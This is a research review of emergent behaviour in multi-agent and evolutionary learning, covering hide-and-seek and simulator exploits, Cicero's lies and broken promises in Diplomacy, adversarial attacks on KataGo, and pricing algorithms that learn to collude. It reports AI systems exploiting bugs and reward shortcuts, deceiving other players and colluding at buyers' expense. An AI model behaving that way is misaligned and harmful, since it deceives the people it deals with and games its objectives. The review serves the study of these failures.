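*Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) is less useful as a check on the original experiment. It added drone-like flight, which makes ramps much less necessary, and trained hiders and seekers by different methods. It also used curriculum learning, in which designers arrange the training from easy to hard, whereas the original experiment was meant to show that competition can supply such a curriculum by itself.

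### The control that is missing

The agents that Baker and colleagues trained without competition earned a reward for novelty. In the simplest version, reaching a situation S earned 0.1/√N(S), where N(S) is the number of visits to that situation, so the first visit earned 0.1 and the hundredth earned 0.01.

The results depended on which details determined whether a situation was new. When only the positions of the boxes counted, a lone agent moved around a lot and shifted many boxes. When their rotation and speed also counted, the agent could find novelty without doing much of interest, and it moved the boxes far less. Movement was also low in tests with one to three agents where everything they could observe counted. A more sophisticated novelty reward, designed for such complicated observations, did only slightly better.

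This is decent evidence that competition can direct agents toward useful objects without a designer choosing what they explore, but it is weak evidence about surfing. The novelty agents had no fort to enter and no hider to find, so surfing would have earned them little. Baker and colleagues had even removed the ramps, which an agent needs to get onto a box, for the agents later used in four of five follow-up tests.

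One of those follow-up tests comes closer to a real single-agent control. A lone agent had to build a shelter around a cylinder, and it lost reward for every line of sight from the outer walls that reached the cylinder. Agents that learned this task from scratch eventually did as well as agents previously trained in hide-and-seek, and they learned slightly faster. So agents can learn to build shelters without a rival if they are rewarded for it directly. In hide-and-seek, competition made shelters worthwhile even without a direct reward for building them.

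An equivalent test for surfing would reward a lone seeker for seeing a motionless dummy inside a fort, with the ramps locked at the edge of the arena and the boxes left free. If the seeker learned to surf, competition would have mattered only because it produced that situation. If the seeker failed after equally long training in equally varied arenas, the case that seekers needed opponents that kept changing would be stronger.

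### Wrestlers, kickers and evolved creatures

Contests between simulated bodies go back at least to 1994. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* shows creatures made of jointed blocks that Sims evolved to swim, walk, jump, follow a target or compete for a green cube. From a population of typically 300, a program kept the best fifth and replaced the rest with altered copies and combinations of the survivors. The individual creatures didn't learn by reinforcement.

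In the contest, two creatures started on opposite sides of the cube and had eight simulated seconds to get control of it. If a creature finished at distance d from the cube and its opponent at distance e, its basic score was

1 + (e − d)/(e + d).

A creature at distance 1 from the cube, with an opponent at distance 3, scored 1.5, and the opponent scored 0.5. A creature could therefore raise its score by keeping its opponent away from the cube as well as by getting close to it. Some creatures pushed their opponents aside or pinned them down, and others covered the cube. The overall winner swept the cube sideways with one arm and caught it with the other. In some runs the lead changed many times, but in at least one run a population never developed a way to counter its opponents' strategy. That failure is consistent with the theory that rivalry can stall.

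In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) used reinforcement learning for similar contests. In their sumo game, the winner received +1000 and the loser −1000, and both received −1000 for a draw. The agents at first also earned small rewards for basic skills such as standing, but these rewards faded out early in training. One sumo agent learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. In a penalty shootout, the kicker learned to move quickly left and right near the ball to fool the defender. These feints are deception in the sense used here, but they are also normal play in such a contest.

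Bansal and colleagues report no simulator exploits, so physical contests don't always produce them. But when the early rewards were never phased out, some agents learned poor substitutes for winning. Some sumo agents stood up and moved to the center of the ring, and a kicker carried the ball toward the goal instead of kicking it. These agents lost to ones that had trained mainly on winning. In this case, a competitive reward reduced the problem of agents pursuing the wrong goal, because an opponent could defeat a strategy that only collected the early rewards.

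Bansal and colleagues also compared a sumo-trained humanoid with one that had learned to walk alone, placing each in simulated wind with no opponent. At the weakest force, the sumo agent lasted 372 steps on average and the walker 179. At the strongest, they lasted 123 and 95. The result shows that sumo taught a transferable skill, but not that an opponent was needed to teach it. Sumo trains an agent to stay upright while something pushes it, and walking in an empty arena doesn't, so a fairer comparison would use a lone agent that had trained against random pushes.

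### Exploits found without a rival

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolved programs and creatures that surprised their designers. In many of these cases, members of the population competed to reproduce, but each one's score depended only on its own performance, so it gained nothing by outwitting another.

When Sims rewarded his creatures for speed on land, some evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. He later guarded against a similar shortcut in the cube contest by letting each body settle before the start and making taller creatures begin farther back. The physics and scoring rewarded falling in both settings, whether or not there was an opponent.

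Other creatures exploited outright errors in the simulator, which approximated motion in separate time steps. Some swimmers twitched small body parts so quickly that the approximation errors added up and propelled them through the water. Some jumpers knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air.

Lehman and colleagues describe similar cases from other laboratories:

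- A simulator for soft robots used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Robots evolved to have very few cells, sank slightly into the ground between steps, and moved along on the force that pushed them back out.
- A program for braking aircraft on a carrier applied such an enormous force that the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. The landing then received a perfect score for gentleness.
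- Robots in a video game found a wiggle that let them walk up vertical walls, so they no longer had to learn to go around them.
- A program playing the Atari game *Q\*bert* found an unknown bug that raised the best score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The game has enemies, but they follow fixed rules and don't learn.

These cases show that agents can exploit simulators even when they have no rivals. They can't show how common exploits are, because Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90 and published a selection. Most of the cases also involve evolution rather than reinforcement learning.

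### What competition adds

Agents in hide-and-seek exploited flaws in the simulator, and agents trained without competitors have found similar flaws. The evidence suggests that competition usually keeps agents exploring, which leads them to such exploits, and also changes which exploits are worth using.

That may explain why surfing took so long to appear. The braking program began to exploit the overflow almost immediately, and a typical run of Sims's evolution tested at most about 30,000 creatures, while the seekers needed 380 million games. These numbers aren't directly comparable because the methods and tasks were so different. Still, a lone agent can easily find an exploit that raises its score directly, whereas surfing required a long chain of actions that helped the seekers only after the hiders had learned to build forts and lock up the ramps.

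Some exploits require a rival. Lehman and colleagues describe a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, in which one evolved program opened with a move extremely far away. Its opponents tried to extend their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. The move worked only because of this flaw in the opponents' software. In another experiment, small robots scored points for finding food and avoiding poison. After robots came to treat a blue light as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to shine blue lights at the poison.

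Researchers still do not know how many more simulator exploits competition causes. Neither Baker and colleagues nor Bansal and colleagues counted exploits with and without an opponent after equal amounts of training. Lone agents have also exploited simulator faults, so removing the rivals would not make a faulty simulator safe to train in.

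## Experiments in games: deception, aggression and exploited weaknesses

A research group in Lausanne ran the experiment in which competing robots evolved to shine blue lights at poison. When the group measured such signals in each generation, it found that the robots were closer to withholding signals than to sending false ones.

### Robots that stopped giving away the food

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) simulated groups of ten robots in a square arena with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. The food and poison both gave off red light, so a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the colored paper underneath. Each robot gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. It could also switch on a blue light visible to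 the others.

A neural network with 33 weights controlled each robot, and evolution set the weights. In each generation, the best 200 of 1,000 robots supplied the genes for the next 1,000, which the researchers assigned to groups at random. They ran 500 generations and repeated the process 20 times.

The first robots flashed blue light at random. As robots got better at finding the food and staying there, more of their flashes came from near it, and other robots evolved to drive toward the light. This was bad for the robots already feeding, because only eight of the ten could fit around the food. Robots that did not flash while feeding therefore left more offspring.

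To measure how much the light gave away, Mitri and colleagues ranked the four quarters of a robot's view by how much blue light each contained. They then recorded the share of time pᵢ that the food lay in the quarter with rank i. The uncertainty about the food is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and the information in the light is

I = (H_max − H)/H_max,

which is 0 if the light gives no clue to the food's direction and 1 if it gives a perfect one. The average rose to 0.12 by generation 16 and then fell sharply.

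In the control, the robots emitted light at random half the time, and evolution couldn't change this. Their light stayed more informative than when light emission could evolve, and robots remained more strongly attracted to it (0.20 against 0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1). The comparison shows that robots gave away less information once they could control their lights. But they competed for food in both versions, so it can't show that competition was the reason. A better control would score each group as a whole, so that no robot gained by hiding the food's location. Floreano, Mitri and others had tried this in 2007 and found that helpful signals evolved readily when selection acted on whole groups of genetically similar robots.

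National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* describes the result as deceit, whereas Mitri and colleagues write of suppressing information. The second description fits better, because a robot that stops emitting light near food withholds information from others but doesn't mislead them. The remaining light still gave some indication of where the food was. The policy did evolve because of its effect on rivals, but the intent to deceive is the observers' interpretation.

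Some robots kept lighting up near the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5 percent never did so, but 11.2 percent did so more than half the time. As the light became less informative, robots paid less attention to it, so hiding it brought less benefit. Similarly, the receivers in the earlier payoff table stop relying on a sender who lies too often.

### Bluffing in poker

A poker bluff leads the opponent to a false conclusion, and a simple example shows why a program would learn to bluff. Suppose the pot holds 10 chips. Ann has an unbeatable hand half the time and a worthless one otherwise, and only she knows which. She can bet another 10 chips, and Bob must then match the bet or fold. If her hand is worthless and she doesn't bet, she loses the pot.

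If Ann bets only on good hands, Bob learns to fold whenever she bets. She wins the pot half the time, or 5 chips on average. If she bets on every hand, Bob learns to call every time. She then wins 20 with a good hand and loses 10 with a bad one, which again averages 5. But if she bets on all her good hands and half her bad ones, she averages 7.5 whatever Bob does. A third of her bets are then bluffs, which is just enough to make calling and folding equally good for him.

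A poker program can use counterfactual regret minimization to learn through self-play how often to take each action. For each decision, it calculates how much more it would have won by acting differently. It adds up these regrets over many hands and chooses actions with larger totals more often. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of its strategies over training approaches a Nash equilibrium, which in poker includes bluffs. Brown and Sandholm used the method in Libratus, a program that beat top professionals at two-player no-limit poker.

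The program can make this calculation without representing Bob's beliefs or aiming to change them. The bluff is still deception in the sense used here, because it earns chips only when Bob wrongly concludes that the hand is good. Against a script that always called, each bluff would lose 10 chips, so a program trained against that script should stop bluffing.

### Cicero's promises

Whether an agent is being deceptive is more debatable in the board game Diplomacy, because players make promises in words. Players negotiate in pairs and then all reveal their moves at once, and nothing obliges them to keep their promises (*Should I Trust You?*, 2025). Meta's program Cicero (2022) played at a competitive human level by combining a planning system that chose moves with a language model that wrote messages. Meta said it had trained Cicero to be largely honest, mainly by tying its messages to its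 planned moves.

*AI Deception* (2023), by Park and others, examined Cicero's games and reached the opposite conclusion. It found that Cicero broke agreements, told outright lies and made a commitment it never intended to keep. Cicero attacked Russia in one game despite an agreement, and once told a human player that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

Cicero's broken agreements are the weakest evidence of learned deception, because Cicero can send a message that matches its plan and then change the plan before the next move. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that Cicero wins most games but concludes that it hasn't mastered communication and persuasion, which would require, among other things, keeping its words and actions consistent. Some of the betrayals may therefore be failures of coordination between the part of the program that writes messages and the part that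 chooses moves.

Cicero's claim to have a girlfriend was certainly false, and *AI Deception* suggests that it may have made the other player more trusting. But Cicero's language model had learned from messages between human players, who do talk about their romantic partners. The model could have produced the lie by imitating them, even if the lie never helped Cicero win a game.

A promise that already contradicted Cicero's planned moves would be much stronger evidence of deception. Researchers could check for this by comparing each promise with the plan when it was sent, and could also test whether false messages helped Cicero. Either test would be more useful than arguing about what Cicero "intended." *Should I Trust You?* uses a reward model from Cicero to identify proposals that are likely to be deceptive, and a similar calculation on Cicero's own messages could estimate what it gained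 when someone believed them.

The Cicero experiment also had no control. Cicero's language model learned from people who were themselves competing and sometimes lying, so its falsehoods may come from their text rather than from its own training against rivals. Cicero misled the other players either way, so Meta's claim was too generous, but the case is weak evidence that competition taught a program to lie.

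### Fighting over apples

The evidence on aggression is better because researchers varied how much the agents had to gain from it. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained two agents in a grid world called Gathering. An agent earned 1 point for each apple it collected, and apples grew back after a set delay. Each agent could also fire a beam at the other. Two hits removed the other agent from the game for a set time but earned no points, so the only reason to fire was to have the apples to oneself for a while.

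The measure of aggression was the number of times the agents fired, divided by the time both were in play. Counting the time when one agent was removed would make agents look less aggressive than they were, because the remaining agent had nobody to shoot at. The measure includes missed shots, so an agent that fires often and misses scores as more aggressive than one that needs only two shots.

After 40 million steps of training, agents fired the beam more when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples were very plentiful, an agent couldn't collect them all even by itself, so it had no reason to remove its rival and didn't learn to. This is good evidence that competition for apples caused the aggression, because the beam and the rival were always present while the benefit of removing the rival varied.

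Leibo and colleagues then matched peaceful policies, trained where apples were plentiful or removed agents returned quickly, against aggressive ones. Most of the social dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas, with aggression as the defecting move. Two aggressive agents typically took turns removing each other, and each gathered apples alone while the other was out. The beam has only one strength, so the conflict persists but does not escalate in the strict sense.

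In Gathering, agents that gave more weight to future rewards fired more often, because firing takes time now but brings extra apples later. In the theory of repeated games, patience instead reduces conflict when agents fear retaliation. But the agents in Gathering treated their rival as part of the environment and didn't reason about how it learned, so theory that assumes strategic players may not predict the behavior of simple learners well.

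### Why larger networks were more aggressive

Agents with larger neural networks also fired more often in Gathering, but they were less aggressive in a second game. More capable agents are therefore not always more aggressive.

In Wolfpack, two agents (the wolves) hunt a third. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance earns a reward, which is higher if both are close. Leibo and colleagues measured lone hunting as 2 minus the average number of wolves at a capture, so it is 1 if the wolves always hunt alone and 0 if they always hunt together. The wolves cooperated more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when the reward reached farther. Some pairs met before hunting together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. Larger networks made lone hunting less common.

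According to Leibo and colleagues, a larger network helps an agent learn whichever behavior is harder. In Gathering, collecting apples hardly depends on the other agent, but hitting a moving rival takes aim. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easy and coordinating is hard. Agents with larger networks therefore learned to fight in Gathering and to cooperate in Wolfpack, even though both games contain prisoner's dilemmas.

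Unlike a larger network, a larger store of past play to train on made agents less aggressive in Gathering, probably because the extra experience improved their dodging more than their aim. Capability alone is a poor predictor of aggression in these games, because aggression also depends on which skills an attack requires and whether the target can learn to avoid it.

### Winning without playing well

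The agents in Gathering learned together, but an agent can also train against an opponent that has stopped learning and search for its weaknesses. Gleave and others trained attackers this way in *Adversarial Policies* (2020), against simulated humanoids that Bansal and colleagues had trained through self-play. The attackers often won without performing the task. In one game, where a runner has to get past a blocker, the attacking blocker collapsed on the ground in an odd posture, and the runner fell over without being touched.

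To find out why, Gleave and others hid the attacker's position from the runner. The runner then did much better, so the attacker had been winning through what the runner saw rather than through physical contact. The attacker's strange posture confused the runner, but this isn't clearly deception, because the runner may not have drawn any conclusion from it.

These humanoids weren't very capable, so a better-trained program might not have had this weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. It started with random play and faced early versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones.

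Training the first attacker used 0.13 percent as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, meaning without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. One could dismiss this as a technicality, and a simple rule against early passing stopped the attack in all 1,000 games.

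Wang and colleagues then attacked the corrected program and found a second, much more serious weakness. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and this estimate often doesn't fall until one move before it loses the ring.

This "cyclic" attack took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo. It won 97 percent of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move (a visit is roughly one position examined). At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

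The attacker loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. The results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A human can also carry out the attack without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage.

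### How the defenses fared

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 percent, from cyclic positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after more training against the new version, the attacker won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits with a slight variation of the same trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defense and two other defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In the first new defense, an attacker and KataGo trained against each other in nine alternating rounds, which were intended to exhaust the possible attacks. In the second, the researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, which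 might have explained why it misjudged large rings.

| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
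| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. The other attacks were all forms of the cyclic attack. People saw only slight differences between them and could counter each about equally easily, but KataGo had to learn to counter each one almost separately.

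The defenses had some effect. New attacks generally took more computing, and one attacker that beat the nine-round program at 512 visits almost never won at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. During the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. An arms race can therefore fail because the attacking side explores too few strategies, even though each side keeps adapting to the other.

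*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks succeeded 70 percent of the time against a purely convolutional network but 24 percent of the time against one that mixes convolutional and transformer designs. But the test used 24 games from the original attack, with no newly trained attacker, and KataGo's earlier defenses had also worked well against old attacks. KataGo has since adopted transformers too. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports much stronger analysis and fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but only in ordinary play. It is still not known whether the new networks can withstand a freshly trained cyclic attacker.

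KataGo is very strong in ordinary play. In July 2026, the world's strongest professional, Shin Jin-seo, became the first player to beat it in an official game, and he had a two-stone head start (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). He won the series 2–1 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). The researcher who used the cyclic attack gave KataGo a nine-stone head start and still won. The difference is striking, though he faced an older version, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

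### What self-play leaves untested

In practice, self-play covers only a tiny part of Go, so it can miss even weaknesses that are easy to find. KataGo rarely builds large rings when it plays itself, so it gets little practice at judging them, and more games of the same kind improve its ordinary play without fixing this weakness. There was some reason to expect better, because an idealized form of self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit.

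Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because their vision transformer had it too, which suggests that the type of network isn't the cause. They argue that playing only an identical opponent may discourage exploration. In Ju and colleagues' results, however, the convolutional network that failed 70 percent of the time had learned from a million human games, not from self-play. If that measure is comparable, self-play is only one way to acquire the weakness, and the more general problem is that ordinary games, whether played by humans or programs, contain too few of these positions.

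Neither high average strength nor long use therefore rules out severe failures against an opponent unlike those in training. Go players had studied and practiced with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses until they trained a program to look for them.

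## Pricing algorithms that learn in simulated markets

A pricing program that learns alongside a single competitor adapts to one kind of opponent, as does a Go program that trains against itself. Unlike two Go players, however, two sellers can both gain by adapting to each other, at the buyers' expense. Most of the evidence comes from a market that Calvano and colleagues simulated in 2020. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) has since used that market to test language models.

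### A market with fifteen prices

Two firms each sell one product that costs 1 to supply. In every period they set their prices, p₁ and p₂, at the same time, and each customer buys one of the products or nothing. Let w₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) and w₂ = e^(4(2 − p₂)). Firm 1 then sells

q₁ = w₁/(w₁ + w₂ + 1)

and earns (p₁ − 1)q₁. Economists call this logit demand. A firm that raises its price loses customers gradually, some to its rival and some who stop buying.

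In the one-period Nash equilibrium, both firms charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 each. They would maximize their joint profit by both charging about 1.93, which would earn them 0.338 each. But if one firm then cut its price to 1.47, it would earn 0.368 that period and its rival would earn 0.118.

Each program chooses among 15 equally spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. It remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. It keeps an estimate for every price in every situation, 3,375 in all.

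### One step of learning

Suppose a program in situation s charges price p and earns profit π, which leads to a new situation s′. Q-learning then changes a single estimate:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, p′)].

The bracketed term is the profit just earned plus the estimated value, discounted by δ, of the price p′ that looks best in the new situation. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves toward that sum. The main experiment used α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95.

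For a worked example, we can use the simplified version with two prices, 1.47 and 1.93, that den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, analyzed. The starting estimates assume that the rival will always choose at random. The high price then earns (0.3375 + 0.1180)/2 per period on average, which is worth 4.555 over the long run after dividing by 1 − 0.95. The low price is worth 5.908. Now suppose both firms charged the high price last period and both happen to try it again. Firm 1 earns 0.3375, and its estimate for the high price becomes

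0.85 × 4.555 + 0.15 × (0.3375 + 0.95 × 5.908) = 4.764.

The program's estimate for the low price is still 5.908, so it ranks undercutting higher. That estimate is too high, because each firm's profits would be worth only 4.458 if both always charged the low price, compared with 6.75 if both always charged the high price. The program needs many more updates to correct this, and its rival is changing in the meantime.

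In period t, each program picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt), so that it sometimes tries prices that look bad. With the main setting of β = 0.000004, that probability is 67 percent after 100,000 periods and 2 percent after a million.

### What the pairs learned

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. They ended each session once neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods. Sessions lasted from about 400,000 to several million periods, depending on how long the programs kept exploring.

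In the main experiment, the average profit index was 0.85. In 28 percent of sessions, both programs settled on the same constant price. In another 37 percent, each program held a constant price, but the two prices differed. In the rest, prices cycled, most often between two pairs of prices. In about half the sessions, neither program could have earned more by acting differently in the situations that came up. Across all sessions, the average loss from failing to choose the most profitable action was only 0.2 percent of profit.

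To see why neither firm undercut the other, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period and let the other follow its learned policy. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its own price in response by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it in more than 95 percent of cases, typically by 3 to 4 percent.

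After a small forced price cut, both programs charged even less than the cut price. Calvano and colleagues argue that this makes sense as punishment but is hard to explain as prices simply drifting back to their earlier level. This evidence is suggestive, but den Boer and colleagues show that policies that don't amount to a working cartel can also produce a price war followed by recovery. In their two-price example, firms A and B both charge the low price only after a period in which A undercut B. If A is forced to cut its price, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one, and A loses money. But A never responds when B undercuts, so B could earn more by undercutting in every period, which means these policies aren't an equilibrium.

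The example shows that the price pattern alone doesn't establish collusion, though the separate check for profitable changes rules out this kind of mistake in about half the sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also found that a forced price rise sets off the same drop and recovery, which weakens the evidence that the programs were punishing undercutting.

### More firms and less certain markets

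Calvano and colleagues then varied the market one feature at a time, keeping the learning settings fixed.

| Market | Profit index |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms | 0.85 |
| Three firms | 0.64 |
| Four firms | 0.56 |
| One firm has half the other's costs | 0.76 |
| Large random changes in demand | 0.70 |
| Products that are perfect substitutes | over 0.77 |
| 100 possible prices | 0.70 |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | under 0.60 |

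Some of these falls occurred because the programs learned less well. With four firms, each program must learn over 750,000 estimates. With three firms, longer exploration raised the index from 0.64 to about 0.75. The number of possible prices may matter more than the table suggests. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained every pair for two million periods and found that an index based on price fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100.

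The result also depends on when each firm sets its price. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021), the firms took turns. When there were few possible prices, the programs could learn a collusive equilibrium. As the number of possible prices grew, they increasingly ended up in cycles whose prices were still above the competitive level. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), customers moved back and forth between the firms during these cycles.

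Firms can't always see what their rivals do. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues tested pricing algorithms in a simulated market where a low price could mean that a rival had cheated or that demand was weak. The algorithms still learned to collude if they had enough time. Low prices triggered temporary price wars, even when weak demand was the cause.

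Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review* (2021) describes an experiment by Hettich in which such programs learned to collude faster than Q-learning programs, though with slightly lower profits. Profits fell quickly as the number of firms grew but stayed slightly above the competitive level even with ten firms. In another test the review describes, a deep learner paired with an ordinary Q-learner exploited its slower rival instead of colluding with it.

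In auctions, collusion means bidding too little. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, found that Q-learning bidders learned to bid well below their values in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, but not in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. First-price auctions became more competitive when bidders were told the lowest bid that would have won, which lets a program work out what other bids would have earned.

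### Traders that hold back

Traders who know what a security is worth can collude by trading less. In the standard model, several informed traders place orders, and other people trade for unrelated reasons. A market maker sees only the total and uses it to set the price, so a large order moves the price against whoever placed it. Tran and Yu measure a trader's aggressiveness by its order size per unit of the security's value. In their baseline market, a lone trader does best at 1. Two competing traders choose 0.71 each in equilibrium, while two that maximize their joint profit choose 0.53 each and earn one-eighth more.

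Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found two ways that learning traders can sustain such extra profits without communicating. One is a price-trigger strategy, in which traders become aggressive after a price movement suggests that somebody has traded too much. This strategy appears when there is little random trading and many investors don't respond to information. Under other conditions, the extra profits come from a learning error called over-pruning.

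Over-pruning starts when random trades push the price the wrong way and large orders lose a lot of money. After a few such losses, the program ranks large orders below small ones and stops placing them, so it never corrects its underestimate of their value. Lucky gains have no comparable lasting effect, because the program keeps placing the orders that produced them and soon learns their true value.

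Tran and Yu reproduced this error. Their Q-learning traders ended up 86 percent of the way from competitive to cartel trading. But when the researchers forced one trader to trade more aggressively, it made money and its rival didn't react. Traders designed to consider only the current period, which the threat of later punishment couldn't deter, traded even less. The bias disappeared when the traders also updated their estimates for orders they hadn't placed.

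This is strong evidence that an outcome can resemble that of a cartel even when nobody is enforcing it. Over-pruning also seems possible without a rival, since random trades could discourage a lone trader from placing large orders in the same way.

### Whether the learning is too slow to matter

Den Boer and colleagues argue that the extra profits in the pricing experiment come far too late to benefit the firms. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything a firm earns after the first 165 periods makes up less than 0.1 percent of the total it is trying to maximize. On average, the programs choose prices at random in more than 164 of those 165 periods. They still earn more per period than the competitive profit, 0.280 compared with 0.223, but only because most of the available prices are above the competitive price. If the available prices were spread evenly around the competitive price, random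 choices would earn 22 percent less than the competitive profit.

The calculation is correct, but it takes the discount factor too literally. If a period is one hour, a firm with a factor of 0.95 would give almost no weight to profits a week away. Frick makes a similar point and uses a method that maximizes average profit without a discount factor.

Calendar time is a more serious problem. At one price change per hour, roughly the pace Frick cites for German fuel stations, the 850,000 periods that Calvano and colleagues report for a typical setting would take 97 years. Frick's faster programs would take about six years. But in financial markets, millions of periods could pass within days.

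Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms could train their programs in a simulation first. To test how much training would carry over, they gave trained programs new partners and let them keep learning, without random exploration. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. That recovery still took tens of thousands of periods. Den Boer and colleagues also object that a firm can't simulate customers whose demand it doesn't yet know.

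### Exploration and starting values

High prices also depend on how the programs explore. The two-price market is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and den Boer and colleagues counted how many pairs reached each of the three equilibria possible with a one-period memory. After training, 41 percent of pairs played win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4 percent charged the high price until one firm cut its price and then always charged the low price, and 3.6 percent always charged the low price. The other 53 percent had settled on policies that weren't best replies to each other. Still, both firms charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, which means that many of the high prices came from programs that had not found a collusive equilibrium.

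The timing of exploration explains part of this. A program can't usefully reward or punish a rival that mostly acts at random. In this market, win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only when the probability of a random choice falls below about 29 percent. If exploration ends too soon after that, the programs have little chance to find it. When den Boer and colleagues made exploration fade 100 times faster, the share of pairs in a collusive equilibrium fell from 46 percent to 1 percent.

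*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work by Abada and others in which Q-learning firms didn't collude if they explored enough. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) call the high prices "collusion by mistake". Den Boer and colleagues summarize the finding as the opposite of the usual fear, because more sophisticated programs moved toward competitive prices. But Hettich's and Frick's programs were also more sophisticated than Q-learning and still reached high prices, so the effect must depend on which part of the program improves.

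If the algorithms stop exploring, they may never correct their mistakes. *Learning to Charge More* proves that prices can then stay permanently above the competitive level, and gives a minimum probability of this outcome, for any number of firms.

Starting values mattered less in the original experiment by Calvano and colleagues, where the profit index stayed above 0.70 for every set they tried. But den Boer and colleagues point out that the main set was calculated from profits that a real firm wouldn't know in advance. The two programs also started at the same moment, with identical settings and price lists. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* suggests that firms would need an explicit agreement to coordinate this much.

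A firm might also prefer software other than Q-learning. Den Boer and colleagues tested Exp3, a simple method that chooses prices more often if they have earned more, and doesn't react to the rival's last price. With a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learners each scored 0.49 on an index of total discounted profit. When one firm switched to Exp3, it scored 0.62 and the remaining Q-learner scored 0.26. When both switched, they scored 0.37 each. The choice of software in this test is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm does better with Exp3 whichever program its rival uses, but both do worse if both switch. This is a good reason to doubt that competing firms would independently choose Q-learning, although it doesn't rule out collusion by better programs.

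### Learning from prices the program did not charge

The Q-learning formula updates only its estimate for the price the program charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied programs that also calculate what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price. In the two-price example, a program that has just earned 0.3375 at the high price would also calculate that the low price would have earned 0.3679. Den Boer and colleagues report that programs that learned this way ended up with competitive prices.

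The result fits the auction and trading experiments, where similar information also reduced apparent collusion. It is strong evidence that some high prices persist because a program lacks information about the alternative prices. But according to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, it concerns short-sighted programs, which have no reason to collude. It leaves open whether patient programs with memory would stop colluding if they had the same information. A firm also needs a good model of demand to calculate what it would have earned at prices it didn't charge.

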